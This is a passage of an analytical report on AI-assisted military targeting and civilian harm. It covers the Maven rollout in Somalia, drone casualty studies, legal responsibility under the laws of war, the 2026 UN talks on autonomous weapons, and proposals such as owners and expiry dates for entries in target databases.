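The best case for AI starts with the causes of civilian deaths in military operations. The Center for Naval Analyses (CNA), a research organisation that advises the US military, has studied more than 2,000 incidents from two decades of operations. CNA (2024) traced them to four kinds of failure: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian surroundings, false assumptions and cognitive bias, and not exploring ways to reduce the harm.

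An earlier CNA report, by Lewis and Ilachinski (2022), *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, proposed four tasks for software that seemed feasible with existing techniques:

- Watch the area around a target and warn the crew when somebody enters it, since crews who concentrate on the target can miss this.
- Compare the image behind the collateral damage estimate with a recent one, and point out changes such as extra vehicles beside a house.
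- Notice that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew was following.
- Recognise protective symbols such as the red cross. The Australian military has already tried this in field experiments.

The first of these would help protect the family that moves into a compound after the last intelligence update, provided a sensor could detect them. All four are meant to identify reasons to stop or reconsider a strike, unlike Maven's detection models, which identify possible targets.

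Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a related Palantir tool that searches several data sets at once for schools, hospitals and housing near a proposed target. It always searches the global no-strike list, which can be out of date. It could also search phone locations, aid workers' reports and social media videos, which staff could not review by hand in a fast campaign. This helps address shared error, because a hospital missing from the official list may appear in an aid agency's report. But the user chooses the other data sets, the radius and the number of checks, so hurried staff could run one narrow search of an outdated no-strike list and believe they had checked adequately.

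Software could also prevent clerical mistakes. When staff moved detections by hand across eight or nine systems, they could mistype a coordinate at each transfer. If one transfer in 1,000 introduced an error, eight transfers would leave errors in about 8 targets in 1,000. Automatic transfer would prevent most of those errors, but it would also pass on a wrong label without anyone rereading it.

Of the four failures CNA identified, AI seems best suited to addressing poor understanding of civilian surroundings. RAND's *Bridging Tech and Humanity* (2023) similarly predicts that language models will supplement analysts by filling gaps in their thinking. But AI could make biased judgment worse, because people in experiments readily followed wrong advice. Lewis and Ilachinski were also unsure that anyone would build the protective tools. They saw no armed forces trying to field capabilities because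 they would protect civilians, and called what remained "a matter of will".

### Somalia before and after Maven

The most direct public test of these hopes is *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), which examined the early use of Maven in Somalia. Namir Shabibi carried out the investigation for Airwars, a non-profit that records civilian harm in war, and The Intercept also published it as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*.

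According to Manson's book, Maven's computer vision reached Baledogle, an air base that American special forces used, in December 2017. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years before that date with those for the two years after. The first three rows below follow the summary in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), and the last is calculated by division.

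| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

Most of the increase in deaths comes from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for 19. The evidence that individual strikes became more dangerous is weak. The proportions correspond to roughly 9 harmful strikes before and 31 after. If the risk per strike had stayed the same, a difference in proportions that large would still occur by chance about a quarter of the time.

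Shabibi concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced civilian harm or made targeting more accurate. He says other factors contributed to the rise in harm, and that AI's role is nearly impossible to establish because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. The Intercept's headline suggests a stronger conclusion than his.

The article contains no response from the Pentagon. A Palantir spokesperson called Maven's technology critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", which does not address the Somali figures.

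In March 2019, Amnesty International reported civilian deaths during part of the same period. US Africa Command (AFRICOM), which runs the operations in Somalia, rejected all of its findings (The Intercept, 2019). The command argued that the militant group al-Shabaab spreads doctored footage and coerces residents into making false claims (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AFRICOM Pushes Back Against Claims of Civilian Casualties*, 2019). Weeks later, AFRICOM admitted that a strike at El Buur in April 2018 had killed civilians, which it had denied for a year (Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*). The Pentagon's inquiry acknowledged the deaths of a woman and a child but found that the attackers had followed standard procedures (Pulitzer Center, 2023), which would mean that stricter compliance with those procedures would not have prevented the deaths.

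Shabibi also describes a strike in which wider coverage may have led to deaths. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A farm worker named Barakat lost his right arm, and two of his friends died. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. By this account, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the crucial question was who was in it. The men had been safe until then because nobody had noticed them. Wider coverage protects civilians only if people also get better at identifying what the software finds.

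### What else changed in Somalia

The US government loosened its rules nine months before Maven arrived. In March 2017, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", according to another report by The Intercept (2019). Until then, forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) describes a lower threshold for strikes, a lower standard of certainty about civilian casualties, and approval by lower levels of command instead of the White House. Even without new software, these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the share that harmed civilians.

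Strikes became more frequent almost immediately. Amnesty counted 34 in 2017 after the designation, according to an AFP report on SpaceWar, while AFRICOM's total for the whole year was 35. Amnesty counted 47 in 2018. The surge therefore began about eight months before Maven arrived, and those months fall in the "before" half of Shabibi's comparison. A fairer test would compare those eight months with the months after Maven arrived, because the looser rules applied to both.

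The enemy also changed slightly. Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026) dates the first American strikes on the Islamic State in Somalia to 3 November 2017. But the United States struck that group only 15 times before January 2025, compared with at least 213 strikes on al-Shabaab, so this change explains little.

Partner forces make it harder to establish who was responsible for civilian harm. In August 2017, community leaders in Bariire accused troops accompanied by American advisers of killing nine civilians in a raid. Internal documents obtained by The Intercept (2020) list seven reports of American and allied attacks in the first half of 2019 that allegedly killed or wounded at least 18 civilians. AFRICOM publicly acknowledged none for the year. Maven may not be involved in a strike when partner troops supply the information for it. Information from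 the ground was also poor. A senior Somali security official quoted in The Nation's *Death From Above* said there was not enough intelligence to justify the strikes.

Even the date of Maven's arrival is a poor guide to when the troops began using it. They disconnected the algorithms at first, so Maven was installed but not in use for an unknown part of the "after" period.

The figures fit several explanations. Maven may have prevented some deaths while the looser rules caused more, or it may have helped crews find targets they knew too little about to judge. It may also have made little difference. The figures are evidence against the idea that introducing AI is enough to reduce civilian deaths.

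Civilian harm can also rise even if each strike is less likely to cause it. Suppose a force carries out 100 strikes without AI, and 20 per cent of them harm civilians. With AI it carries out 250, and 10 per cent do. The rate halves, but the number of harmful strikes rises from 20 to 25. Shabibi notes that the rise in Somalia is consistent with Maven's aims, which included finding more targets and finding them faster.

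### Precise drones in Afghanistan

Drone attacks in Afghanistan were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as attacks by crewed aircraft, according to a study by Larry Lewis, who also co-wrote the CNA report on AI. Lewis examined classified data on air attacks from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He did the study for the US military's own office for joint analysis, according to Geographical Imaginations (2013), a blog on the geography of war. As with AI, many people had expected drones to spare civilians, because drones can watch a site for hours and hit it with a small guided missile.

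The Guardian reported that drones had caused ten times as many casualties as crewed aircraft, but Lewis explained in Geographical Imaginations' *Playing a blinder* that he was comparing the risk that each attack would harm civilians. When an attack did harm civilians, the average number of casualties was about the same for both kinds of aircraft. To use invented numbers, 1,000 attacks by crewed aircraft at a risk of 1 per cent would produce 10 harmful attacks, while 50 drone attacks at 10 per cent would produce 5.

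A later CNA report, discussed in Just Security, used the result to argue that an aircraft's characteristics alone do not determine how much harm it causes. Harm also depends on how analysts identify the people on the screen, what they know about the neighbourhood, and how the crew and its commander make decisions. Lewis and Ilachinski make the same point about precision-guided bombs, which do not protect civilians mistaken for fighters.

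The study covers one year of one war, and outsiders cannot check its classified data. Drones may also have flown riskier missions. Lewis stressed that the result was specific to that place and time. Still, he could compare attacks from the same war and period, and he knew which kind of aircraft had carried out each one. Nobody outside the military has equivalent information about Maven.

### Claims of improvement

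No government or independent group appears to have published evidence that AI-assisted targeting reduced civilian harm in a war. Israeli officials have said that AI gives them better collateral damage estimates and fewer targeting errors. An article in Just Security argued that the rising death toll in Gaza, more than 18,000 by December 2023, undermined this claim. Arab Reform Initiative's *Data, Decisions, and Death* cites Israeli military data indicating that 83 per cent of the dead by May 2025 were civilians, although it considers AI only one contributor. These figures make it hard to believe that AI made the campaign as a whole precise, but they can't be used to work out how many people the same army would have killed without AI, under the same rules and with the same number of strikes.

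The longer American record shows no obvious improvement either. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* describes a review, based on Airwars data, of 884 air operations by the United States and its coalitions between 2007 and May 2025. The ratio of civilians to combatants killed was highest, at 2.3 to one, in the first months of Trump's second term, when Maven was already in wide use. However, the investigators linked civilian harm to the rules for authorising strikes, and a few months are a small sample that one or two very deadly strikes can dominate. The Pentagon has acknowledged killing more than 140 civilians in two attacks in Yemen in 2025, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026).

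Lauren Spink of the advocacy group Center for Civilians in Conflict told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help armed forces improve their record on civilian harm, but she sees a tension between the speed it offers and the time needed to understand who lives around a target. David Deptula, a retired general who welcomes such tools, doesn't think they would apply to a war with China, in which he expects thousands of targets a day and few civilians near the most important ones.

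### Missing records and disputed deaths

A strike in Iraq shows how hard it can be even to establish whether AI was involved. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, then Central Command's chief technology officer, said that computer vision had helped find them. The Pentagon later accepted that the strikes had killed one civilian, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student.

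Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a Central Command spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used it in the targeting. The spokesperson then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of those Moore had described. Airwars had reviewed hundreds of the military's civilian harm assessments and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets. In The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’*, Jessica Dorsey, a professor of international law, argues that a state has a responsibility to know whether it used AI in a strike.

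The casualty counts are also uncertain. *Back Again* (2023), a study of the Somali campaign, drew on Airwars data for 329 likely American strikes on al-Shabaab or al-Qaeda, of which AFRICOM claimed 245. AFRICOM has confirmed six civilian deaths in Somalia, while Airwars estimates up to 170 in 103 incidents, according to Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟*, an Arabic report that cites The Guardian.

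Part of the gap comes from different standards of proof. Airwars rates a claim as "fair" if it has at least two credible sources, while AFRICOM accepts responsibility only if the evidence shows that it was more likely than not responsible. For example, AFRICOM confirmed carrying out strikes near the town of Jamaame on 14 and 15 November 2025, but did not accept that they had killed the 10 to 12 civilians reported dead. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link Jamaame civilian deaths to US strikes* adds that a monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 deaths in the area over the following days, but its count combined deaths from air strikes and ground fighting.

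Other air forces may be responsible for some deaths. In November 2026, Anews' *US-UAE covert drone strikes in Somalia reportedly killed civilians* reported on a Guardian investigation into undeclared Emirati strikes from a base shared with the United States. One attack killed two men who, according to a relative, were collecting frankincense. AFRICOM said it did not carry out a strike that day, and the Emirates did not respond.

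Researchers also have fewer strikes conducted without AI to use for comparison. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran. If nearly every strike used the software, the Iranian campaign has no comparison group for estimating what would have happened without it.

### What data would settle the question

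The military would have to keep a record for each target of which programs detected, ranked or described it, what the reviewers saw, how long they took and whether they overrode the software. The record would have to include rejected targets, because casualty counts don't show the strikes that a warning prevented. This seems feasible, since the NGA already puts a standard notice on intelligence products made with AI, and staff could copy that notice into the strike file.

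Independent investigators would then have to search equally hard for civilian harm after strikes with and without the software, and compare strikes made under similar rules, on similar targets and in similar terrain. If units received a new tool at different times during one campaign, the units still waiting could serve as the comparison group. Researchers would need about 900 strikes in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 20 to 15 per cent in the share of strikes that harm civilians, but the Somalia data cover only 217 strikes in total.

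Withholding a working civilian-warning tool to create a comparison group would be hard to defend. Researchers could instead give targeting staff the files of past strikes whose outcomes are known, let half of the staff use the tool, and count the wrong targets each group approves and the lawful ones it rejects. This would test whether the tool improves judgment. To learn whether commanders use the time the tool saves to examine each target more closely or to strike more targets, researchers would have to count strikes and deaths across a whole campaign.

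## Who is responsible when a decision is spread along a chain

An armed force that can't establish whether software helped choose a target will also struggle to establish who was responsible. The law of armed conflict imposes duties on people, states and armed groups, not on software. People are therefore responsible for every legal duty in a decision chain, including those that depend on a program's output.

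### The duties and whom they bind

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions are the practical steps that keep an attacker from breaking these two rules by mistake.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the precautions. It requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to:

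- do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection;
- choose weapons and methods that avoid or at least minimise harm to civilians;
- refrain from any attack likely to cause excessive civilian harm.

A separate clause requires an attack to be cancelled or suspended once it becomes apparent that the target isn't military or that the harm would be excessive. The clause doesn't specify who must act, so it also covers the people who carry out the attack. The article opens with a wider duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians in all military operations.

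Many governments take "feasible" to mean practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. How much an attacker must check therefore depends partly on the time available. Under Article 52, an attacker who doubts whether a school or a house serves the enemy's military must presume that it does not.

More than 170 states have joined the Protocol, including Russia, Ukraine and nearly all NATO members. The United States and Iran signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. As a treaty rule, Article 57 therefore bound none of the three governments at war in Iran in 2026. Distinction, proportionality and the core of the precautions still bind them as customary law, which develops from what states consistently do because they believe the law requires it.

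The United States accepts that attackers must take feasible precautions but has disputed some details. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual long denied that the presumption about doubtful objects was customary law. A 2023 revision requires decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates that they are military objectives.

### From the analyst to the developer

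The words "plan or decide" were disputed from the start. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol in 1982, it declared that these duties applied only to commanders of battalions and larger units. It withdrew that declaration in 2005. The table shows how the duties apply to five people connected with the strike on the radio relay station.

| Person | Does this person "plan or decide"? | What the law demands |
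|---|---|---|
| Analyst who records the mast as purely military | Probably, if the folder serves a particular attack | Look for civilian use and report doubts |
| Legal adviser | Disputed, because the adviser recommends and the commander decides | Advise on the actual evidence, including its gaps |
| Commander who approves the list | Yes | Make sure that someone has verified the target, and weigh the civilian harm |
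| Pilot | Usually not, in a planned strike | Break off if the target turns out to be civilian |
| Developer of the labelling program | No | Nothing directly under Article 57 |

The analyst's responsibility is the hardest to settle. Article 57 makes more sense if it is read broadly, so that target development counts as planning, because analysts do most of the verification and a commander who reads a summary can't redo it from the beginning. A narrow reading would place no duty on the analyst who noticed the school in Minab in 2019, since someone who studies possible targets in peacetime isn't planning any particular attack. However, the broad reading gives legal duties to thousands of junior staff who may never learn which of their folders led to a strike.

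States have to deal with the developer indirectly, through Article 36 of the Protocol, which obliges them to determine whether international law would prohibit a new "weapon, means or method of warfare". Lawyers disagree on whether a program that only recommends targets is a means or method of warfare. A developer who knowingly helped an army attack civilians could be an accomplice to a crime, but one who merely chose a poor alert threshold would not be.

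### The argument that responsibility disappears

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government's decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines which learn create a "responsibility gap", because nobody can fully predict what they will do. Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to autonomous weapons in 2007. In a targeting chain the two problems combine:

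1. A person deserves blame for a wrong strike only if he or she intended it or could reasonably have prevented it.
2. Each person in the chain relied on the one before, and the last human reviewer relied on a program.
3. Each had good reason to do so, because the organisation had given that check to someone else and the earlier results were usually right.
4. Therefore nobody deserves blame, although the strike killed people whom the law protects.

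A committee advising the prosecutor of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal reviewed the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and concluded in 2000 that the aircrew were not responsible for having been given the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information. It recommended no investigation and did not identify anyone at that agency who should be held responsible instead. No learning machine was involved, so the gap in responsibility came from the division of work alone.

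Step 3 is the weakest part of the argument because reliance that is reasonable for one target may be unreasonable as a policy for a whole campaign. In the invented example of reviewers who share a false record, about one approved target in 960 was wrong. At those odds, an officer can sensibly trust a single approval. But if a commander approves 5,000 such targets, the chance that at least one is wrong exceeds 99 per cent, assuming errors are independent across targets.

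The law doesn't require a campaign without mistakes. The same committee wrote that if precautions work in a very high percentage of cases, a few failures don't prove them inadequate. But it also said that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering and evaluating information about targets. So even if every reviewer behaved reasonably, the people who designed and ran the system may still have to explain why they omitted a simple check that would have caught the error. The argument for a gap leaves out the people who built the chain because it covers only those inside it.

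### Command responsibility and negligence

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders are criminally liable if they knew, or should have known, that their subordinates were committing crimes and failed to prevent or punish them. The doctrine usually doesn't cover an officer who runs a careless targeting process, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. An analyst who carelessly leaves a database out of date has normally not committed a war crime, and a program is not a subordinate in this sense because it can't commit a crime or be punished.

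Negligence fits such a process better. American military law allows a court martial for dereliction of duty, which can consist of simple neglect. After the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six others. But people can neglect a check only if it was part of their job. An analyst asked only to look for recent changes, for example, would not be negligent for missing that an unchanged building was a school. A vague division of work can therefore protect everyone involved from a finding of negligence.

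Victims face a further obstacle in American courts. After the *Vincennes* shot down the airliner Iran Air 655, plaintiffs sued the government and companies involved in building the Aegis combat system. In 1992 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of the lawsuit, holding that neither the government nor the companies owed a duty of reasonable care to people against whom the military directs force in combat. A supplier of targeting software could probably rely on the same reasoning.

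### State responsibility

Which person failed matters much less when the state is held responsible. Under the general rules of international law, the acts of every state organ, from the analyst to the commander in chief, count as acts of the state. Those rules contain no general requirement of intent. If the armed forces as a whole did not do everything feasible to verify a target, the state has broken the law, even if no individual deserves punishment.

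Scholars disagree on whether an honest and reasonable mistake about the facts means that the state committed no violation. A state has a poor claim to that excuse when one of its own analysts had recorded the correct information in one of its tools, because its ignorance resulted from its own unconnected databases.

State responsibility therefore closes most of the gap in principle, but enforcing it depends heavily on the state's consent. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the International Criminal Court, which in any case tries individuals rather than states. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction, and in 2018 the United States announced its withdrawal from the treaty with Iran that had sometimes given the court jurisdiction. The United States has paid for past mistakes without accepting legal liability. It agreed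 to pay $4.5 million to the injured and the families of those killed in the Belgrade embassy bombing, $28 million for the building, and $61.8 million for the Iranians killed on Flight 655. These payments help the victims but don't establish who should have checked.

### Legal assessments of the Minab strike

Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026), published after the first reports that outdated data had led to the strike, concluded that the United States had violated the laws of war. The organisation based this on the customary duty to do everything feasible to verify a target. It treated war crimes as a separate question, since they require an individual to have acted deliberately or recklessly. It called for an investigation into what those responsible knew or should have known, for prosecutions where appropriate, and for full reparation.

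Human Rights Watch also found no evidence of a military objective in or near the school grounds. This finding is weaker because a Revolutionary Guard base is next door. Even if the base was a lawful target, that would not justify aiming at the school. If the attackers were aiming at the base, they would still have had to weigh the expected deaths of children against the military advantage.

The UN-backed mission went further and found reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. The best argument for recklessness would be that senior officers knew the database was unreliable and still used it for a thousand targets without rechecking each one. Auditors had documented the database's deficiencies in 2020. The counterargument is that officers could know the database contained old entries without knowing that a particular building was probably a school. Courts also differ on the standard.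 The Yugoslavia tribunal accepted recklessness for attacks on civilians, while the International Criminal Court's statute normally requires intent and knowledge.

The US government does not appear to have published a legal position on the strike, but its general position suggests a likely defence. The standard in its Law of War Manual is whether decision-makers acted in good faith on the information available to them at the time. After an American aircraft killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military acknowledged that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict. But it denied that the attack was a war crime, a term General Joseph Votel said was typically reserved for intentional acts. Sixteen service members received administrative discipline, and none faced criminal charges.

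The Pentagon and Human Rights Watch are closer on the difference between a violation and a crime than their public statements suggest. They are more likely to disagree about recklessness and about whose information counts. The analyst's 2019 note never reached the commander, so it is irrelevant if his knowledge is the test, but it is the most damaging evidence in the case if the test is what the state knew. Judging by the commander's knowledge suits the trial of an individual, but applying that test to the state as well would reward an armed force for keeping inconvenient information from its commanders.

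### Directive 3000.09 and other existing rules

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. The 2023 revision excludes systems "that are not weapon systems", an exclusion that most naturally covers a separate program that ranks targets for an officer to consider. The directive does mention software that finds possible targets, points them out to an operator or ranks them, but as part of a semi-autonomous weapon, which is intended to attack only targets that an operator has selected.

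A Pentagon lawyer could try to bring the Maven Smart System under the directive by calling it equipment that belongs to the weapons it serves. This would stretch the text, and its effect would be limited. The directive's strictest safeguard requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its use in the field, but semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from both reviews.

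The directive also requires people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons to use appropriate care. That list is narrower than "plan or decide" and leaves out the analyst. The developer must meet requirements for testing and for controls that trained operators can readily understand, but again only for a weapon system.

| Rule | Binding? | Does it cover software that only recommends targets? |
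|---|---|---|
| Article 57, precautions | On parties to the Protocol; its core binds all states as custom | Indirectly, because people must verify what it recommends |
| Article 36, legal review | On parties to the Protocol | Disputed |
| Directive 3000.09 | Within the Pentagon | No, unless it is part of a weapon system |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy (2023) | No | Yes |
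| UN expert group's elements (2026) | No | No, if people determine the specific target and the timing |

The Political Declaration, which the United States launched and more than 50 states have endorsed, is the only rule in the table meant to cover military AI in general. Under it, states should train personnel to understand a system's limits and should reduce the risk of automation bias, but nobody can enforce these measures.

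### What the UN expert group agreed

Since 2014, states have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty has 128 parties and separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Decisions require consensus, so one government can block them. On 4 September 2026, a group of governmental experts adopted "elements" for a possible instrument but left open whether it would be legally binding.

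The elements describe a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and attack a target without an operator intervening. According to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news report that draws on the official documents, states should operate such weapons under responsible human command. They should suitably limit the types of target, the area and the duration, and be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and automation bias, and responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

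An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained more detail on people's work. Under it, states were asked to provide understandable interfaces and training, review significant modifications to a weapon, and investigate incidents that might involve violations. At a preparatory meeting the following September, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared, according to an automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

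The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) pointed out that the draft report circulated in July omitted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and no longer restricted autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks and warships. Other objects become military only through their use, purpose or location, and may become civilian again before the weapon arrives. The ICRC gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers for a while and then returns to civilian service. A telephone mast that an invading army has taken over raises the same problem, so under the ICRC's proposal a commander could not send an autonomous weapon to find it.

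Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, explained what the definition covers, according to an automatic UN transcript of the session. If the people planning or carrying out an attack choose a particular enemy formation, that counts as a specific group of targets. If they choose only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon finds the individual tanks, the weapon falls under the definition. He also stressed that a system's capabilities matter, whatever its designers intended.

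Governments can agree on these words and still read them differently. In the same session, Türkiye, which has not joined Protocol I, said that references to human control and judgment set no new legal standard. It added that the word "must" describes only the obligations each state already has.

### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's parties met from 16 November to decide what should follow, and finished early on 21 November. On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda by demanding that observers speak only at the end, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. The conference never adopted its agenda or rules of procedure.

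It did endorse the elements and give the experts a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. They are to write an instrument on how international humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. The decision does not use the word "negotiate". The group will meet for ten days a year and must itself work by consensus, so any member can block a recommendation for a binding protocol.

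The compromise lies between two proposals. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year's meeting of the parties. The United States proposed a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029.

Supporters of a treaty argue that general principles let each state decide how much control is enough. They want a ban on weapons whose effects people can't predict and on weapons that target people. Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots warned that such weapons could become entrenched in military practice before any rules exist. The campaign counts 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument (Edwards, 2026, *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*). In October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to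 call for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

The American working paper argued that governments can revise a non-binding document more easily as technology changes and apply it without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomous functions can reduce the danger to civilians when used properly, and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. Russia likewise told the preparatory meeting that existing law is sufficient. It called human control important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

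Flexibility is a fair argument, but a first version in 2029 would hardly keep pace with the technology either. The opponents' better point, though they seldom put it this way, is that a protocol binds only the states that join it. Without the United States, Russia and Israel, it would leave out several of the armed forces most likely to use these weapons. Supporters can answer that a protocol may still influence what manufacturers sell and what allies tolerate. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers banned a weapon before anyone used it in war, and 111 states had joined it by May 2026.

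Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement to extend the talks a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument remained open, Anews reported. Stop Killer Robots called it "watered-down", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Both descriptions are accurate, because the new mandate covers an instrument itself rather than only its elements, but no government has accepted a new obligation. If the experts fail again, supporters could take the issue to the General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations.

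### Whether rules for weapons can reach the earlier links

Even a strict treaty based on the agreed definition would not have applied to the missiles that hit the school in Minab. By all accounts, people had approved the target beforehand, and a Tomahawk sent to chosen coordinates does not select its own target. The treaty also would not cover a program like Lavender as long as an officer approves each person as a target and the time of the attack, even if the approval takes 20 seconds.

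This boundary creates a bad incentive, because a state could take a system outside the rules by adding an officer who approves whatever appears on the screen. Under the agreed elements, states are to counter automation bias in autonomous weapons, but most of the experimental evidence for that bias concerns people who receive recommendations. Ekelhof objected in 2018 that the debate considered the weapon and ignored the decisions leading to its use, and that objection still applies to the 2026 text.

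There are serious arguments against extending the rules. A general rule on software that influences targeting would also cover maps, weather forecasts and programs that estimate civilian harm. Burdensome reviews could delay tools that protect civilians as well as tools that find targets. Foreign inspectors could hardly verify how an army's classified software ranks targets, although they would have similar trouble with the software inside an autonomous drone. Widening the subject would also give opponents another reason to withhold consensus in a forum created to deal with weapons. And a commander might treat official certification of the software as an excuse not to check the target.

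Article 57 already requires people to verify a target, whatever tool they use, and those who think existing law is enough can cite this. But it doesn't specify which of a dozen people must do the checking, or what they need to see. Human Rights Watch has proposed that no targeting decision should rest solely on automated recommendations. The word "solely" makes the proposal too easy to satisfy, because a hurried approval by someone who has seen only the recommendation would arguably be enough.

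A narrower rule would avoid most of these objections. It could apply only to software whose output people use to establish that a person or object is a lawful target, or that no civilians are nearby. In the relay strike, it would cover a program that labels the mast as military but not one that plans the aircraft's fuel. The state would have to name someone to check that output against separate evidence before the attack and to answer for that check. The rule would leave the commander's duty intact and make it harder for everyone in the chain to claim that the check was someone else's job. A government could adopt it for its own forces without waiting for 127 other governments to agree.

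## How a military organisation can be changed to keep control

Assigning someone to check a program's output achieves little if that person has only three minutes, no other source of information and no way to stop the strike. According to Ekelhof, armed forces have to change their mind-set, structure and decision-making before people can stay in control when using such software.

By mind-set she means the habit of thinking in terms of hardware. She wants armed forces to understand the benefits and risks of software as well as they understand aircraft. The structural problem is that services and regional commands develop their systems separately. A Pentagon official told her that newly acquired software generally didn't work with existing systems. Separate systems can isolate information, as happened with the analyst's 2019 note on the Minab school, which sat in a tool with no link to the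 targeting database. She considers decision-making the most important area, because software redistributes people's tasks and somebody has to decide who does what.

Much of Ekelhof's discussion of mind-set and structure is about adopting software faster. She wants armed forces to take more risks, as technology companies do. The American military has since become much quicker to adopt AI, but that did not give reviewers more time or evidence. Keeping control requires a different change in mind-set, in which superiors value a well-founded rejection of a target as highly as a new target. Ekelhof also leaves open what the new decision-making process should look like.

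### Cheap prediction and expensive judgment

In *Prediction and Judgment* (2022), the economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay explain why organisations matter more as software improves. They treat AI as a cheap way to predict, which means using data to fill in missing information. Decisions also require judgment, which they define as working out what matters and how much. When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it and need more of whatever goes with it, so cheap prediction makes good data and sound judgment more valuable.

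In the relay strike, a program can predict that the mast carries military traffic. People still have to decide how much it matters if the townspeople cannot call an ambulance. Goldfarb and Lindsay distinguish four situations, here with examples from targeting:

| | People can specify the judgment in advance | The judgment depends on the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Good data** | Automation can work: a missile approaching a ship | People and machines work together: a well-documented relay that may serve civilians |
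| **Poor data** | Automation is premature: an old database entry and a fixed rule | People decide: an enemy commander who may be in secret peace talks |

An armed force cannot easily tell which situation it is in. The Minab compound was a fixed site with an official classification, so it looked suitable for quick processing, but the data were wrong. An armed force needs a procedure for finding such errors at every link of the decision chain, but Goldfarb and Lindsay, who argue mainly from economics, do not offer one.

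### Owners and expiry dates for database entries

Every entry in a target database should have an owner who is accountable for its description of how the site is used. The owner should be a post rather than a person, because people change jobs. The entry should show when the latest picture was taken, when someone last established what the site is for, and when that finding expires. Once it has expired, nobody should be able to put the site on a target list until the owner renews the finding.

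The owner of a target's database entry should have to identify the building again and cite evidence from outside the database before renewing the entry. A new picture alone should not be enough, because staff reviewed the Minab building several times without correcting its entry. The same rule should cover the no-strike list, because the outdated entry in the Belgrade case was the embassy's address.

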